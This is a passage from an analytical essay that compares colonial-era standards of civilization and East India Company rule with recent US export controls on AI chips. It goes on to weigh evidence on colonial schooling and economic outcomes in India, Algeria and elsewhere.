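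That is a fair description of Japan, but the requirements gave outsiders a way to gain recognition only when the states that already had it agreed in advance to be bound by the result. Britain's treaty with China left Britain free to decide whether China qualified. Even for Japan, the benefit to defendants doesn't show that foreign pressure had to take the form of consular courts and fixed tariffs, which lasted for decades while the reforms went on.

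### Three groups of countries for AI chips

The United States has also recently sorted countries to decide which may buy the chips that companies use to train advanced AI. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

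| Group | Countries | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and eighteen partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Middle | All countries outside the other two groups | Licences up to a national cap, with separate allowances for small orders and approved companies |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Applications presumed to fail |

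Partners qualified for the top group because their governments had taken measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted into the wrong hands, and because their business environment encouraged firms to use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. All eighteen were democracies, but the bureau left India, Poland and Switzerland, which were also democracies, in the middle group.

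The cap for a middle-group country was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, in total for 2025 to 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would put the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its cap doubled, but its country stayed in the middle group.

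A company in the middle group with good security could apply separately for approved status, which came with a much larger allowance of chips. The bureau set that allowance to stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

The bureau also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy needs them. The bureau did not restrict using those models over the internet, or weights that a developer had published.

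The rule never took practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and America's partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and has no tiers. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than 12 million units of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports to China and the other countries already subject to licensing still need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The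 Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need one too, except in dealings among companies that Washington has approved in advance.

The bureau will judge applications for the five countries case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how well each country's own export controls work, and how far the country cooperates with the bureau on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

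Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore put new chips in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said that the rule would affect anyone who wanted to own chips, such as telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects, and that firms renting from an American provider would notice it less.

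The exception has a security rationale, because American officials can investigate and punish a company at home more easily than one abroad. It also sends business to American companies. As with the consular courts, the country judging the risk has firms that gain if it finds the risk high, though this doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

There is evidence for the risk. The same adviser said most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years had gone through Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, faced accusations of passing Nvidia chips to customers in China, but said its business was lawful. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Singapore's prime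 minister, Lawrence Wong, said the difference arose because companies booked sales in Singapore and shipped the chips directly to other countries.

Singapore responded to the rule by trying to meet its standard, much as Japan had done with the treaty powers. Wong offered to help American officials inspect chips in Singapore and said the government knew exactly how data centres there used them. Two ministries called the city a "trusted international business hub" and said they were exploring how to obtain "trusted access" for its companies, according to a statement in The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

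### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Singapore was still in favour on 15 November, the day before the bureau released the rule, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on.

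The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" in the text that Tulsa Today reprinted with the State Department's announcement. They agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor", and they plan working groups on supply chains, security and AI adoption. They mention the sovereignty, security and prosperity of their peoples, but not democracy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are hereditary monarchies whose voters cannot remove their rulers.

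The coalition had grown to 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, by the summer of 2026. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics called it non-binding, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. Both are democracies and close American trading partners, so neither form of government nor closeness to the United States explains who belonged.

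Membership does not give a country a general right to buy chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the new licence requirements still cover them. Israel also signed, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so those without a separate approval face immediate disruption.

### How the two systems compare

| | Standard of civilization | Access to AI chips |
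|---|---|---|
| Stated test | Courts, laws and customs that the Western powers accepted, above all in the treatment of foreigners | Risk that chips or computing power will reach China and other embargoed countries |
| Judge | The governments whose citizens held the treaty privileges | The US government |
| Route to promotion | Reform the law, then persuade each treaty power to give up its privileges | Tighten export controls and cooperate with American enforcement, then wait for a licence or a change in the rules |
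| What is withheld | Authority over foreigners and tariffs, and equal standing in law | Advanced chips and large amounts of rented computing power |

American officials justify the chip rules on grounds of diversion and security, not backwardness. They do not claim that Malaysians are unable to govern themselves or would be better off with fewer chips, so the rules are not paternalistic. The rules must be justified as defense, and that justification would fail if a less restrictive measure, such as the inspections Singapore offered, could deal with the threat. The rules also do not make access depend on whether a country is a democracy, although proposals for a coalition of democracies would.

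The loss to the country is also different. Extraterritoriality exempted foreigners from local law, so Japan could not try a foreigner for a killing on its own soil. Singapore keeps its courts, its taxes and its vote in the United Nations, and refusing to sell a country something is not the same as governing it. But the refusal matters more when there are few other sellers, and American law still applies to chips after they enter another country. The controls cover foreign chips made with American technology, and they apply to transfers within a country as well as imports. If a data centre in Thailand begins renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, it may need permission from Washington for chips it installed years earlier.

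The two systems are most alike in who judges. In 1926 the countries being judged at least held one of the commission's thirteen seats. The bureau is accepting public comments on its new rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, and foreign governments can lobby it, but they have no vote. The bureau can also reinterpret its existing rules. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau now maintains that an older control always covered some arrangements in which a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and the bureau advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past deployments "contestable".

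A country's promotion depends on American policy as well as its own conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption that the United States would refuse applications to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later, the United States also placed Singapore, a partner that was offering to open its data centres to American inspectors, under case-by-case review.

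## The East India Company and the problem of holding a distant ruler to account

In India the East India Company became the government, whereas the Western powers that judged Japan and China left both countries with governments of their own. The Company had held a monopoly of English trade with Asia since 1600, and it belonged to shareholders in London, most of whom had never seen India. The larger shareholders elected twenty-four directors (Moir 1990, *Mill on India*), who governed by letter. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta by sail, so a governor could start a war and not be reprimanded for a year.

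### How a trading company became a government

In the 1750s the Company had fortified trading posts at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, and a small army to defend them. Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, captured Calcutta in 1756 in a dispute over its fortifications. Robert Clive retook it for the Company and plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the nawab's army out of the fight. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, and he paid large sums in return. A House of Commons committee later counted more than £2 million in presents that Company men had taken in Bengal between 1757 and 1765.

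The Company soon replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, then fought Mir Qasim after he objected that its traders were evading the duties Indian merchants paid. Its victory at Buxar in 1764 left the Mughal emperor with little choice but to grant it, in 1765, the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company could now use Bengal's taxes to buy goods for London, and spend the rest on an army that conquered more territory to tax. By 1783, according to figures the politician Edmund Burke gave Parliament, it had 60,000 soldiers, £7 million a year in revenue and 30 million subjects.

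Clive told the directors that the grant would bring them a clear gain of about £1.65 million a year. He did not present it as a way to improve Bengal. From 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year as its share.

### The Bengal famine and the revenue

The rains failed in 1769, and in 1770 hunger and smallpox killed people across much of Bengal. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Later writers arrived at ten million deaths by applying this share to an assumed population of about thirty million. The historian Rajat Datta argues that about 1.2 million died, partly because the famine was much less severe in the east of the province.

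Neither number rests on a count. Bengal had no census until 1872, Hastings took office after the worst was over, and a family that had fled looked the same in the tax records as a family that had died. The Company kept better records of its income, which Hastings reported to London:

| Year | Net land revenue of Bengal (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70, when the crops failed | 13.1 |
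| 1770–71, the worst of the famine | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.7 |

Hastings wrote that revenue should have fallen along with the population, but that officials had "violently kept up" the old level. One of their methods was a levy that made surviving villagers pay the share of neighbours who had died or run away. Hastings had some motive to make his predecessors look bad, but he had no motive to invent a rise in revenue that his employers could check against their own accounts.

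The Company did not cause the drought, but its tax collection is harder to excuse, and the figures are strong evidence against any claim that its early rule improved Bengal. The directors could have punished the officials responsible, but they worked for shareholders who received dividends from the taxes.

### Smith on merchants as sovereigns

Adam Smith thought the Company's officials had made the famine worse by interfering with the rice trade. In *The Wealth of Nations* he explained why the Company would govern badly even if its officials were not unusually wicked. A ruler who lives on taxes gains when his country produces more, so he should want as many buyers as possible competing for its goods. A merchant who buys there to sell in Europe wants low prices, and therefore no competing buyers. The Company was both ruler and merchant, and Smith expected it to keep thinking like a merchant.

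In the extract on The Victorian Web, he wrote that such merchants treat the role of sovereign as "but an appendix to that of the merchant". They would use the powers of government to keep out rival buyers and limit at least part of the country's surplus produce to what their own trade required.

The officials in India had even less reason to care about the country. Most traded on their own account and hoped to go home rich. Smith wrote that once an official had left with his fortune, it would not matter to him if an earthquake swallowed the country. The shareholders were not a reliable check on officials either. Many bought stock for the vote that came with it, which helped them find Indian posts for relatives and friends and so gave them, in Smith's words, a share "in the appointment of the plunderers of India".

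If he was right, someone would have to take the trade away from the government. Sending out more honest governors would not be enough, because they would face the same temptations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited the Company in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) as a warning about firms that "capture the state or adopt quasi-state characteristics".

### Parliament steps in

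Parliament first took control because the Company could not pay its debts in 1772 and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act the following year. The Act made Hastings governor-general, gave him four councillors who could outvote him, set up a royal court at Calcutta and forbade officials to accept presents.

In March 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali who had held high office under the nawabs, tested these arrangements when he accused Hastings before the council of taking bribes. Within weeks he was in prison on an old allegation of forgery. The new court convicted him under an English law that made forgery a capital crime, and he was hanged in August. Historians still disagree about whether Hastings was involved in the prosecution. Either way, anyone else in Bengal who knew of wrongdoing by the governor-general now had good reason to keep quiet.

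By 1783 Burke had spent years studying the Company's records. That December he spoke in the Commons for a bill in the name of Charles James Fox, the foreign secretary, which would have put the Company under seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's friends objected that it had bought its powers by charter. Burke agreed that it had, but argued that all political power over others must be "exercised ultimately for their benefit", not purely for the holder's profit. This made the Company's power a trust, and a trustee has to account for what he does and loses the trust if he departs far enough from its purpose. Burke said that Parliament still had a duty to supervise the Company, even though it had sold the Company its authority.

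Burke accepted that a few abuses would not justify breaking a charter. The abuse had to be great, habitual, incurable under the existing system, and damaging to something important. He claimed that the Company's abuses met this standard, and said that it had broken every treaty it had ever made in India. That was a wild generalization, though he offered to prove it from the records.

Burke described Indians as "a people for ages civilized and cultivated", with bankers whose wealth had rivalled that of the Bank of England. His case for supervision therefore rested on the power Britain already held in India, not on Indian incapacity. He compared the British unfavourably with India's earlier conquerors, who had settled in the country and had to live with the consequences of their rule, while young Englishmen made their money and left.

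Burke said that if Britain could not govern India well without corrupting its own government, the two countries should separate. His opponents thought Fox's India bill would corrupt British government, because it would give control of thousands of valuable appointments to commissioners who were mostly Fox's allies. The Commons passed the bill, but George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

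### The trial of Warren Hastings

The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, after his return to England, and his trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788. Burke led the prosecution. He accused Hastings of ruining the raja of Benares with demands for money and then driving him out, of helping to seize treasure from the mother and grandmother of Awadh's ruler, and of taking bribes. Hastings answered that he had needed money to save the British position during wars with Mysore and the Marathas. He also argued that Indian rulers had always held arbitrary power, and that he had inherited it from them.

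Burke used the phrase "geographical morality" to criticise the idea that actions that were crimes in London were not crimes in India. He denied that any ruler could hold arbitrary power, so Hastings could not have inherited it. John Stuart Mill later rejected Burke's premise, because he thought despotism was legitimate over peoples he considered barbarous.

The Lords heard the case on fewer than 150 days over seven years. In April 1795 they acquitted Hastings on every charge. Only twenty-nine peers voted, as many of those who had watched the opening had died or lost interest. The Company gave Hastings a pension of £4,000 a year. Resentment lasted much longer in Company circles, and *India questions in 1853* still attributes the trial to Burke's "spirit of bitterness against the East-India Company".

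The acquittal is weak evidence that Hastings had governed well. The prosecutors had to prove particular crimes, under strict rules of evidence, about events a decade old and thousands of miles away, and Burke's exaggerations did not help their case. The seven-year trial may have frightened later governors. But it was Parliament's most serious attempt ever to punish a governor, and Indians had no part in bringing or deciding the charges.

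### From supervised company to Crown rule

William Pitt, who took office after the government fell, got his own India Act passed in 1784 by leaving most appointments with the Company. The Act created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal nominees. According to Moir, the Company had to give the Board copies of all the letters it received from India, and could not send a reply until the Board had approved or changed it. A Victorian article on The Victorian Web describes the despatches the directors signed as "really the orders" of the minister who headed the Board.

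Pitt's Act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. Over the next few decades the Company's governors conquered most of India anyway. Parliament had made them answer to a minister, but London's letters still took as long to reach them. Mill, who spent his working life drafting such letters, told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that London could set aside very few of the Indian government's acts once it had carried them out. He thought London's most useful power was to criticize those acts as a guide for future ones.

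Parliament reviewed the Company's charter every twenty years. In 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether. This largely removed the conflict of interest that Smith had described in 1776, but shareholders still received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent, paid from Indian taxes. The 1833 Act also opened every post to Indians in principle, but the British continued to fill nearly all the senior ones.

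After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament abolished the Company's government. In 1858 a member of the cabinet, the Secretary of State for India, took over the powers of the Company and the Board. Moir explains that the Secretary had to work with a council of fifteen, mostly men with long experience of India. The Secretary could overrule them on most matters but needed a majority of them to spend Indian revenue. The Company's last directors chose seven of the first members. No Indian joined the council until 1907.

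### Mill's defence of the Company

Mill drafted the Company's petition against abolition, which reached the Commons on 9 February 1858 and the Lords two days later. He argued that the Company had won India at no cost to the Treasury, in the same years that ministers answerable to Parliament were losing America. He added that a minister had held the final say over India since 1784. If the British had governed India badly, he argued, abolishing the Company would give sole charge to the government, which already had more power there than the Company did.

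A commentary on The Victorian Web raises the question of whether Mill defended the East India Company from conviction or to save his employer. His later conduct suggests conviction. He refused a seat on the new council, and in 1861, after the Company had lost power, he made the same argument again in *Considerations on Representative Government*.

Mill predicted that British voters would ignore India for years at a time, then interfere "almost always in the wrong place". Many of them wanted government schools in India to offer Bible lessons to any pupil who asked. This looked fair in England, but Mill thought no Hindu parent would believe the lessons weren't meant to convert their children, just as Irish Catholics wouldn't trust a Protestant school. He also expected voters to side with the British settlers, who regarded any protection for Indians as an injury to themselves, and a minister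 who needed votes would find it easier to give way. Mill preferred permanent specialists, who would have no seats to lose and "no duty to perform except to the governed".

Events partly support his view. In 1836 the government in Calcutta took away the settlers' right to bring civil appeals to the royal court and made them use the same appeal courts as Indians. The settlers called this the Black Act and petitioned Parliament, but the Company's government kept it. In 1883, under the Crown, a bill to let senior Indian judges try Europeans in country districts provoked a much larger campaign. The government gave in and allowed European defendants to demand a jury that was at least half European or American. Criminal trials frightened the settlers more than civil appeals did, so the comparison isn't exact.

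Mill's defence of the Company is also a narrow one. Mill wrote that to govern one country under responsibility to the people of another "is despotism", and that Britain had only "a choice of despotisms". He was therefore arguing only that the Company was better than a cabinet minister, not that Indians could hold either to account. The remaining safeguard was the character of the officials, and he admitted that in India everything depended on it.

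Specialists had also governed Bengal during the famine of 1770. Mill could reply that the Company had since become a different body. By the 1850s it had stopped trading and chose its recruits by competitive examination, but Parliament had forced those changes on it. Mill conceded that parliamentary debate was useful, because it brought misconduct into the open and a few people in Britain would understand what they read.

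Parliamentary oversight was more useful in Madras than he allowed. In 1852 a society of Indians there petitioned Parliament about the land revenue, and two years later members of the Commons raised allegations that officials tortured peasants who could not pay. The Madras government had to appoint a commission, which reported in 1855 that the Indian subordinates who collected the revenue commonly used torture. The Company's specialists had employed these men for decades, but there was no inquiry until the governed complained and a Parliament of ill-informed foreigners took up the matter.

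Nobody in India had a similar chance to answer Mill's petition. In it, Mill assured Parliament that "the masses of the population" had stayed loyal in 1857, although landholders and peasants in Awadh had joined the rebellion. He also asked that any new council include experts in revenue, law, diplomacy and war, and men who knew Bengal, Madras, Bombay and the Punjab. He did not ask for Indian members, though a political association in Calcutta had petitioned six years earlier for Indian seats in the legislature.

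## Whether colonial rule educated and enriched its subjects

Mill defended the East India Company as the least bad despot available, but by his own test in *On Liberty*, its rule also had to actually improve Indians. Historians and economists can check, at least in part, whether it did. Schooling is a fair place to begin because Mill expected peoples to become fit for liberty by learning, and British officials wrote down what they wanted Indian schools to do.

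### Macaulay's Minute

In 1813 Parliament told the East India Company to spend at least 100,000 rupees a year on reviving Indian literature and promoting science. From 1823 a committee in Calcutta used much of the money to fund colleges that taught Sanskrit and Arabic and to print books in those languages. By 1835 the committee was evenly split between Orientalists, who wanted to continue this policy, and Anglicists, who wanted to teach in English. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a politician and essayist who had arrived the year before as legal member of the governor-general's council, sided with the Anglicists.

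Macaulay admitted in *Minute by the Hon'ble T. B. Macaulay*, dated 2 February 1835, that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but he still ranked one shelf of a good European library above the whole literature of India and Arabia. His better argument, drawn from the education committee's accounts, was that students would pay to learn English, while the government had to pay them to learn Sanskrit. In three years the committee had spent about 60,000 rupees on printing Arabic and Sanskrit books and had sold less than 1,000 rupees' worth, while a society that published English schoolbooks made a profit of 20 per cent.

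Macaulay thought the government too poor "to attempt to educate the body of the people", according to the extract in Macmillan's *Rammohun Roy and Thomas Babington Macauley on Education for Indians*. He wanted it instead to form a class of interpreters, "Indian in blood and color, but English in tastes", opinions, morals and intellect. They would add scientific terms to the Indian languages until those languages could be used to convey knowledge to the rest of the population.

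Henry Thoby Prinsep, a secretary to the government, answered that Parliament had meant the money for Indian learning. *Lord Macaulay* (Thirumalai, 2003) reprints his objections. About eight thousand Muslims in Calcutta signed a petition against closing their college. In London, Mill drafted a despatch in 1836 rebuking the government in Calcutta. He argued that a people could not do most of its learning in a foreign language, and that European ideas would reach Indians best through scholars they already respected. The minister in charge refused to send the despatch. Mill's father had taken a different view twelve years earlier, when he criticized the Sanskrit colleges in a despatch. The governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, had already adopted Macaulay's policy by the time Mill wrote, though Bentinck's successor restored some of the Sanskrit and Arabic colleges' funding.

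Some Indians wanted European learning too. In 1817 wealthy Hindus in Calcutta had founded a college that taught English, at their own expense. In 1823 the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy had asked the government to pay for teaching in mathematics, chemistry and anatomy instead of a new Sanskrit college. This supports Macaulay's claim about what students wanted, but it weakens the case for foreign rule, because Indians who founded an English college themselves did not need a despot to make them learn.

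### What the schools delivered

India already had schools when the British came. In the 1820s Sir Thomas Munro, the governor of Madras, asked his district officers to count those in his province, and they reported 12,498 schools with 188,650 pupils among nearly 13 million people. Fewer than 5,000 of the pupils were girls, and the poorest castes rarely attended. Allowing for boys taught at home, Munro thought the level of education was lower than in Britain but higher than it had been in most European countries not long before. The counts were rough, so nobody can say exactly how much colonial schools added.

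Macaulay's plan should have produced a small educated class first and a literate public later. Universities opened in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in 1857 and turned out lawyers, doctors, clerks and journalists, but a literate public did not follow. In the 1911 census, seventy-six years after the Minute, about one man in ten and one woman in a hundred could read and write. In 1951, four years after independence, about 18 per cent of Indians over five could.

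The colonial government of India spent very little on elementary schools. In 1910 Gopal Krishna Gokhale, an Indian member of the governor-general's legislative council, cited figures for what several countries spent on elementary education per inhabitant. England and Wales spent ten shillings, Japan one shilling and twopence, Russia sevenpence halfpenny, and India barely a penny. India was the poorest of these countries and would have spent less under almost any government, but poverty does not explain the whole gap, since Russians were not seven times as rich as Indians. Gokhale then introduced a bill to let local authorities make primary schooling compulsory for boys. The council, where British officials voted with the government, rejected it in 1912 by 38 votes to 13.

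In Algeria, where Tocqueville had reported the collapse of Muslim schools by 1847, Ferry later pressed for French schools for Muslims. French settlers, who could vote when most Muslims could not, controlled the town councils. They did not want to pay for the schools and blocked them, and in 1908 a settlers' congress called for an end to primary schooling for Muslims. When the war of independence began in 1954, only about one Muslim child in seven was at school, and roughly nine adults in ten could not read.

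The economist Élise Huillery studied the budgets of French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies, and found that French taxpayers supplied only about 2 per cent of its public revenue. Africans paid the rest, and a disproportionate share of the revenue went to the salaries of French officials.

This evidence does not prove that Indians or Algerians would have had more schools without foreign rule, but it does show that the two governments did not treat mass education as urgent. Spending so little on schooling is hard to reconcile with the argument that their subjects' ignorance justified ruling them.

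### Approval from people the rulers have taught

Some defenders of empire hoped that its subjects would later be grateful. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a respectable version of this idea in 1972, suggesting that parents who restrain a child are betting that the child will come to see they were right. Macaulay's plan raises a difficulty with making the same bet on a people. If a government sets out to give a class English opinions, and its members later approve of English government, their approval may only show that the lessons worked.

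Suppose a conqueror closes a country's schools, opens his own, teaches for forty years that his rule rescued the country, and then holds a fair vote in which four-fifths of the people thank him. If he had taught them that his rule was robbery, perhaps four-fifths would have condemned it. If the vote would have followed the teaching either way, the vote is not evidence of whether he ruled well. The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a general test based on this idea, in which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

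Defenders of colonial schools can reply that all education shapes values, and that no government could claim its people's approval if approval counted only when no authority had influenced it. Ferry's schools in France taught Breton children to speak French and love the republic, and teachers punished pupils who spoke Breton in class. Few people conclude that modern Bretons' approval of France doesn't count.

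The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o answered from his own childhood in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986). He grew up speaking Gikuyu at home, in the fields and for his first four years at school. In 1952 the colonial government declared a state of emergency and took over the schools that Kenyan nationalists ran, and English became the language of teaching. Teachers caned children caught speaking Gikuyu, or hung a metal plate round their necks with words such as "I am stupid". To find the culprits, they gave one pupil a button in the morning to pass to anyone he heard using the language, so the children learned to inform on one another. Ngũgĩ remembered a boy who earned distinctions in his other subjects but failed the whole examination because he failed English, and went to work for a bus company.

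Ngũgĩ concluded that such schooling made a child look at his own home from the outside and feel ashamed of it, and he went back to writing fiction in Gikuyu. The Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe, who had also been through colonial schools, disagreed with him about what to do next. Achebe said he had been given the English language and intended to use it.

Teachers in Brittany punished and shamed their pupils much as teachers in Kenya did. But Breton fathers could vote for the deputies who made the school laws, whereas the government in Kenya took away the schools that parents had founded themselves. Defenders of colonial schooling are right that all education shapes values, but this does little to justify colonial rule. A country's schooling is tolerable because its people have some control over what the schools teach, and Macaulay's pupils lacked that control.

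If officials trained a class of Indians to admire British rule, opposition from that class deserves more weight than its approval, because those who opposed British rule did so against their training. Macaulay half expected such opposition. He told the House of Commons in 1833 that Indians with a European education might one day demand European institutions, and that this would be the proudest day in English history. Much of the leadership of the Indian independence movement came from the class he had wanted to create.

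### Directly ruled and princely India

Measures of wealth avoid this difficulty, since a road or clinic exists whatever people think of the government that built it. India's record is mixed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that between 1870 and 1913 income per head rose by about a quarter in India and nearly doubled in Japan. By 1947, India's had fallen slightly from its 1913 level. The best evidence for British rule concerns railways, although independent countries built them too. The economist Dave Donaldson found in *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) that when the railway reached a district, real farm income there rose by roughly a sixth.

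Economists have compared parts of the colonial world that were under different degrees of foreign rule. These comparisons can mislead. If the British took the most fertile land, for example, their districts would look rich because of the soil. Lakshmi Iyer (2010) avoided this problem in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*. About 45 per cent of the territory had remained under Indian princes, who ran their internal affairs while the British controlled their defence and foreign policy. Iyer compared these areas with those the British ruled directly, decades after independence, when both had the same national government.

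British districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields than princely districts, but they also had more rain, about 1,500 millimetres a year against 1,080. Iyer therefore looked for areas that had come under British rule by accident. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, claimed a state for the Company if its ruler died without an heir by birth, whereas earlier governors had usually accepted adopted heirs.

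Eight princes died without heirs in those years. The Company annexed four of their states, Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur, which make up sixteen of the twenty modern districts concerned. The other four were not annexed, for reasons outside Dalhousie's control. In Karauli, for example, the directors in London overruled him. Of the sixty-five other states still under princes in 1848, Dalhousie annexed only three, one of them Awadh. A childless prince's death thus made British rule much more likely, and there is no obvious reason it would otherwise affect the number of schools in the area in 1981.

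Her result for middle schools takes three steps.

1. In 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a middle school was 6.1 percentage points lower in the districts of the eight heirless princes than in the others, after allowing for rainfall, latitude and similar differences.
2. The prince's death did not always bring British rule, and some states fell to the British without it. On average, it raised the chance of British rule by about 67 percentage points.
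3. If British rule caused the whole gap, then changing the ruler in 67 districts out of 100 produced a difference of 6.1 points. Changing it in all 100 would produce 6.1 divided by 0.67, or about 9.1 points.

Only about 25 villages in 100 had a middle school, so a loss of nine is more than a third of the average. By the same method, British rule left about 20 fewer villages in 100 with a good road, against an average of 43, and raised infant mortality in 1991 by about 27 deaths per thousand births, against an average of 80. The advantage in farming disappeared. Iyer puts literacy in 1911 at 5.2 per cent, and even then it was about 3 percentage points lower under direct British rule.

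These results rest on only eight rulers who died without heirs, so Iyer shuffled the heirless label among the states at random to see how often chance alone would give similar results. It did so about one time in twenty for her combined measure of public services, but about one time in seven for middle schools alone. When she compared only districts within the same modern Indian state, the overall gap shrank from about 5 points to just over 1. She also looked at princes who died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed states for that reason. Their districts had no significant shortage of services overall, which suggests that annexation mattered rather than the death itself, though they had fewer primary schools.

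Her explanation is accountability. The British deposed the rulers of 21 of the 71 princely states in her data between 1858 and 1947, usually replacing them with relatives, so a prince who governed badly risked losing his throne, while a British district officer who did so could expect only a transfer. In 1936 two-thirds of these officers had held their posts for less than a year. States whose princes the British had deposed did no better than British districts. Some of the other princes were well ahead of the British in schooling. Travancore announced free primary education in 1817, and Baroda made it compulsory in 1892, while the neighbouring Central Provinces, under British rule, did not pass a compulsory education act until 1920.

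A defender of empire may claim some of the credit, because the princes governed under a British threat of dismissal. If so, the threat was enough and the British did not need to govern the districts themselves, which suggests that direct rule, at least, did not meet the condition of necessity. It also complicates Mill's complaint, made about Awadh, that British protection had made princes worse. Protection may well have done so where princes faced no real danger of dismissal.

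In *The Colonial Legacy in India*, Iyer and Weir (2024) repeated the comparison with later censuses and found that the gaps did not last. The figures below are the share of villages with each facility in directly ruled districts minus the share in princely ones, in percentage points.

| | 1961 | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | −12.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +5.4 |
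| Middle school | −6.8 | −8.7 | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| Road | −7.7 | −18.9 | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

Iyer and Weir conclude that the differences had disappeared by 2001. This overstates the evidence for middle schools, where the estimate had barely changed since 1991 and had only become less precise. The claim looks sound for 2011. They credit programmes that aimed to bring every village up to a minimum standard, which is plausible, although they did not test this separately. In about sixty years, elected governments seem to have closed a gap that the colonial government had left.

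Other studies using the same division of India have reached different answers. A Cato Institute research brief, which uses satellite images of districts' lights at night, reports that poorer areas were catching up by nearly 6 per cent a year where princes had ruled and by 2 per cent where the British had. Kundu and Vats (2021) found investment 8 to 10 per cent lower in directly ruled areas. But Iyer and Weir list studies that find more private investment in those areas, as well as more cooperation among citizens, less inequality between castes and more power for women. Women may have more power there partly because directly ruled districts underwent colonial legal reforms while others kept their traditional systems, a difference noted in Basis Point Insight's *Did British Rule Leave Indian Women Better Off in the Long Run?*. British rule may have both weakened some old hierarchies and built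 too few clinics.

### Islands, settlers and sugar

In the study most favourable to colonial rule, *Colonialism and Modern Income*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006) compared 80 small islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that those with longer colonial histories were richer. Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, puts the effect of each extra century as a colony at 45 per cent more income per head in 2000 and 2.6 fewer infant deaths per thousand.

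Because Europeans might have taken the best islands first, Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns to estimate the effect of colonization. Sailing ships needed steady winds, so Europeans reached some islands early and often and left others alone. Guam lay on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines and had a Spanish settlement by the end of the sixteenth century. Pohnpei, in calmer waters, saw few Europeans even after its discovery. Wind has hardly mattered to shipping since steam replaced sail, so any link between wind and income today should come through colonization. The windier islands were richer, by about as much as the simple comparison suggested.

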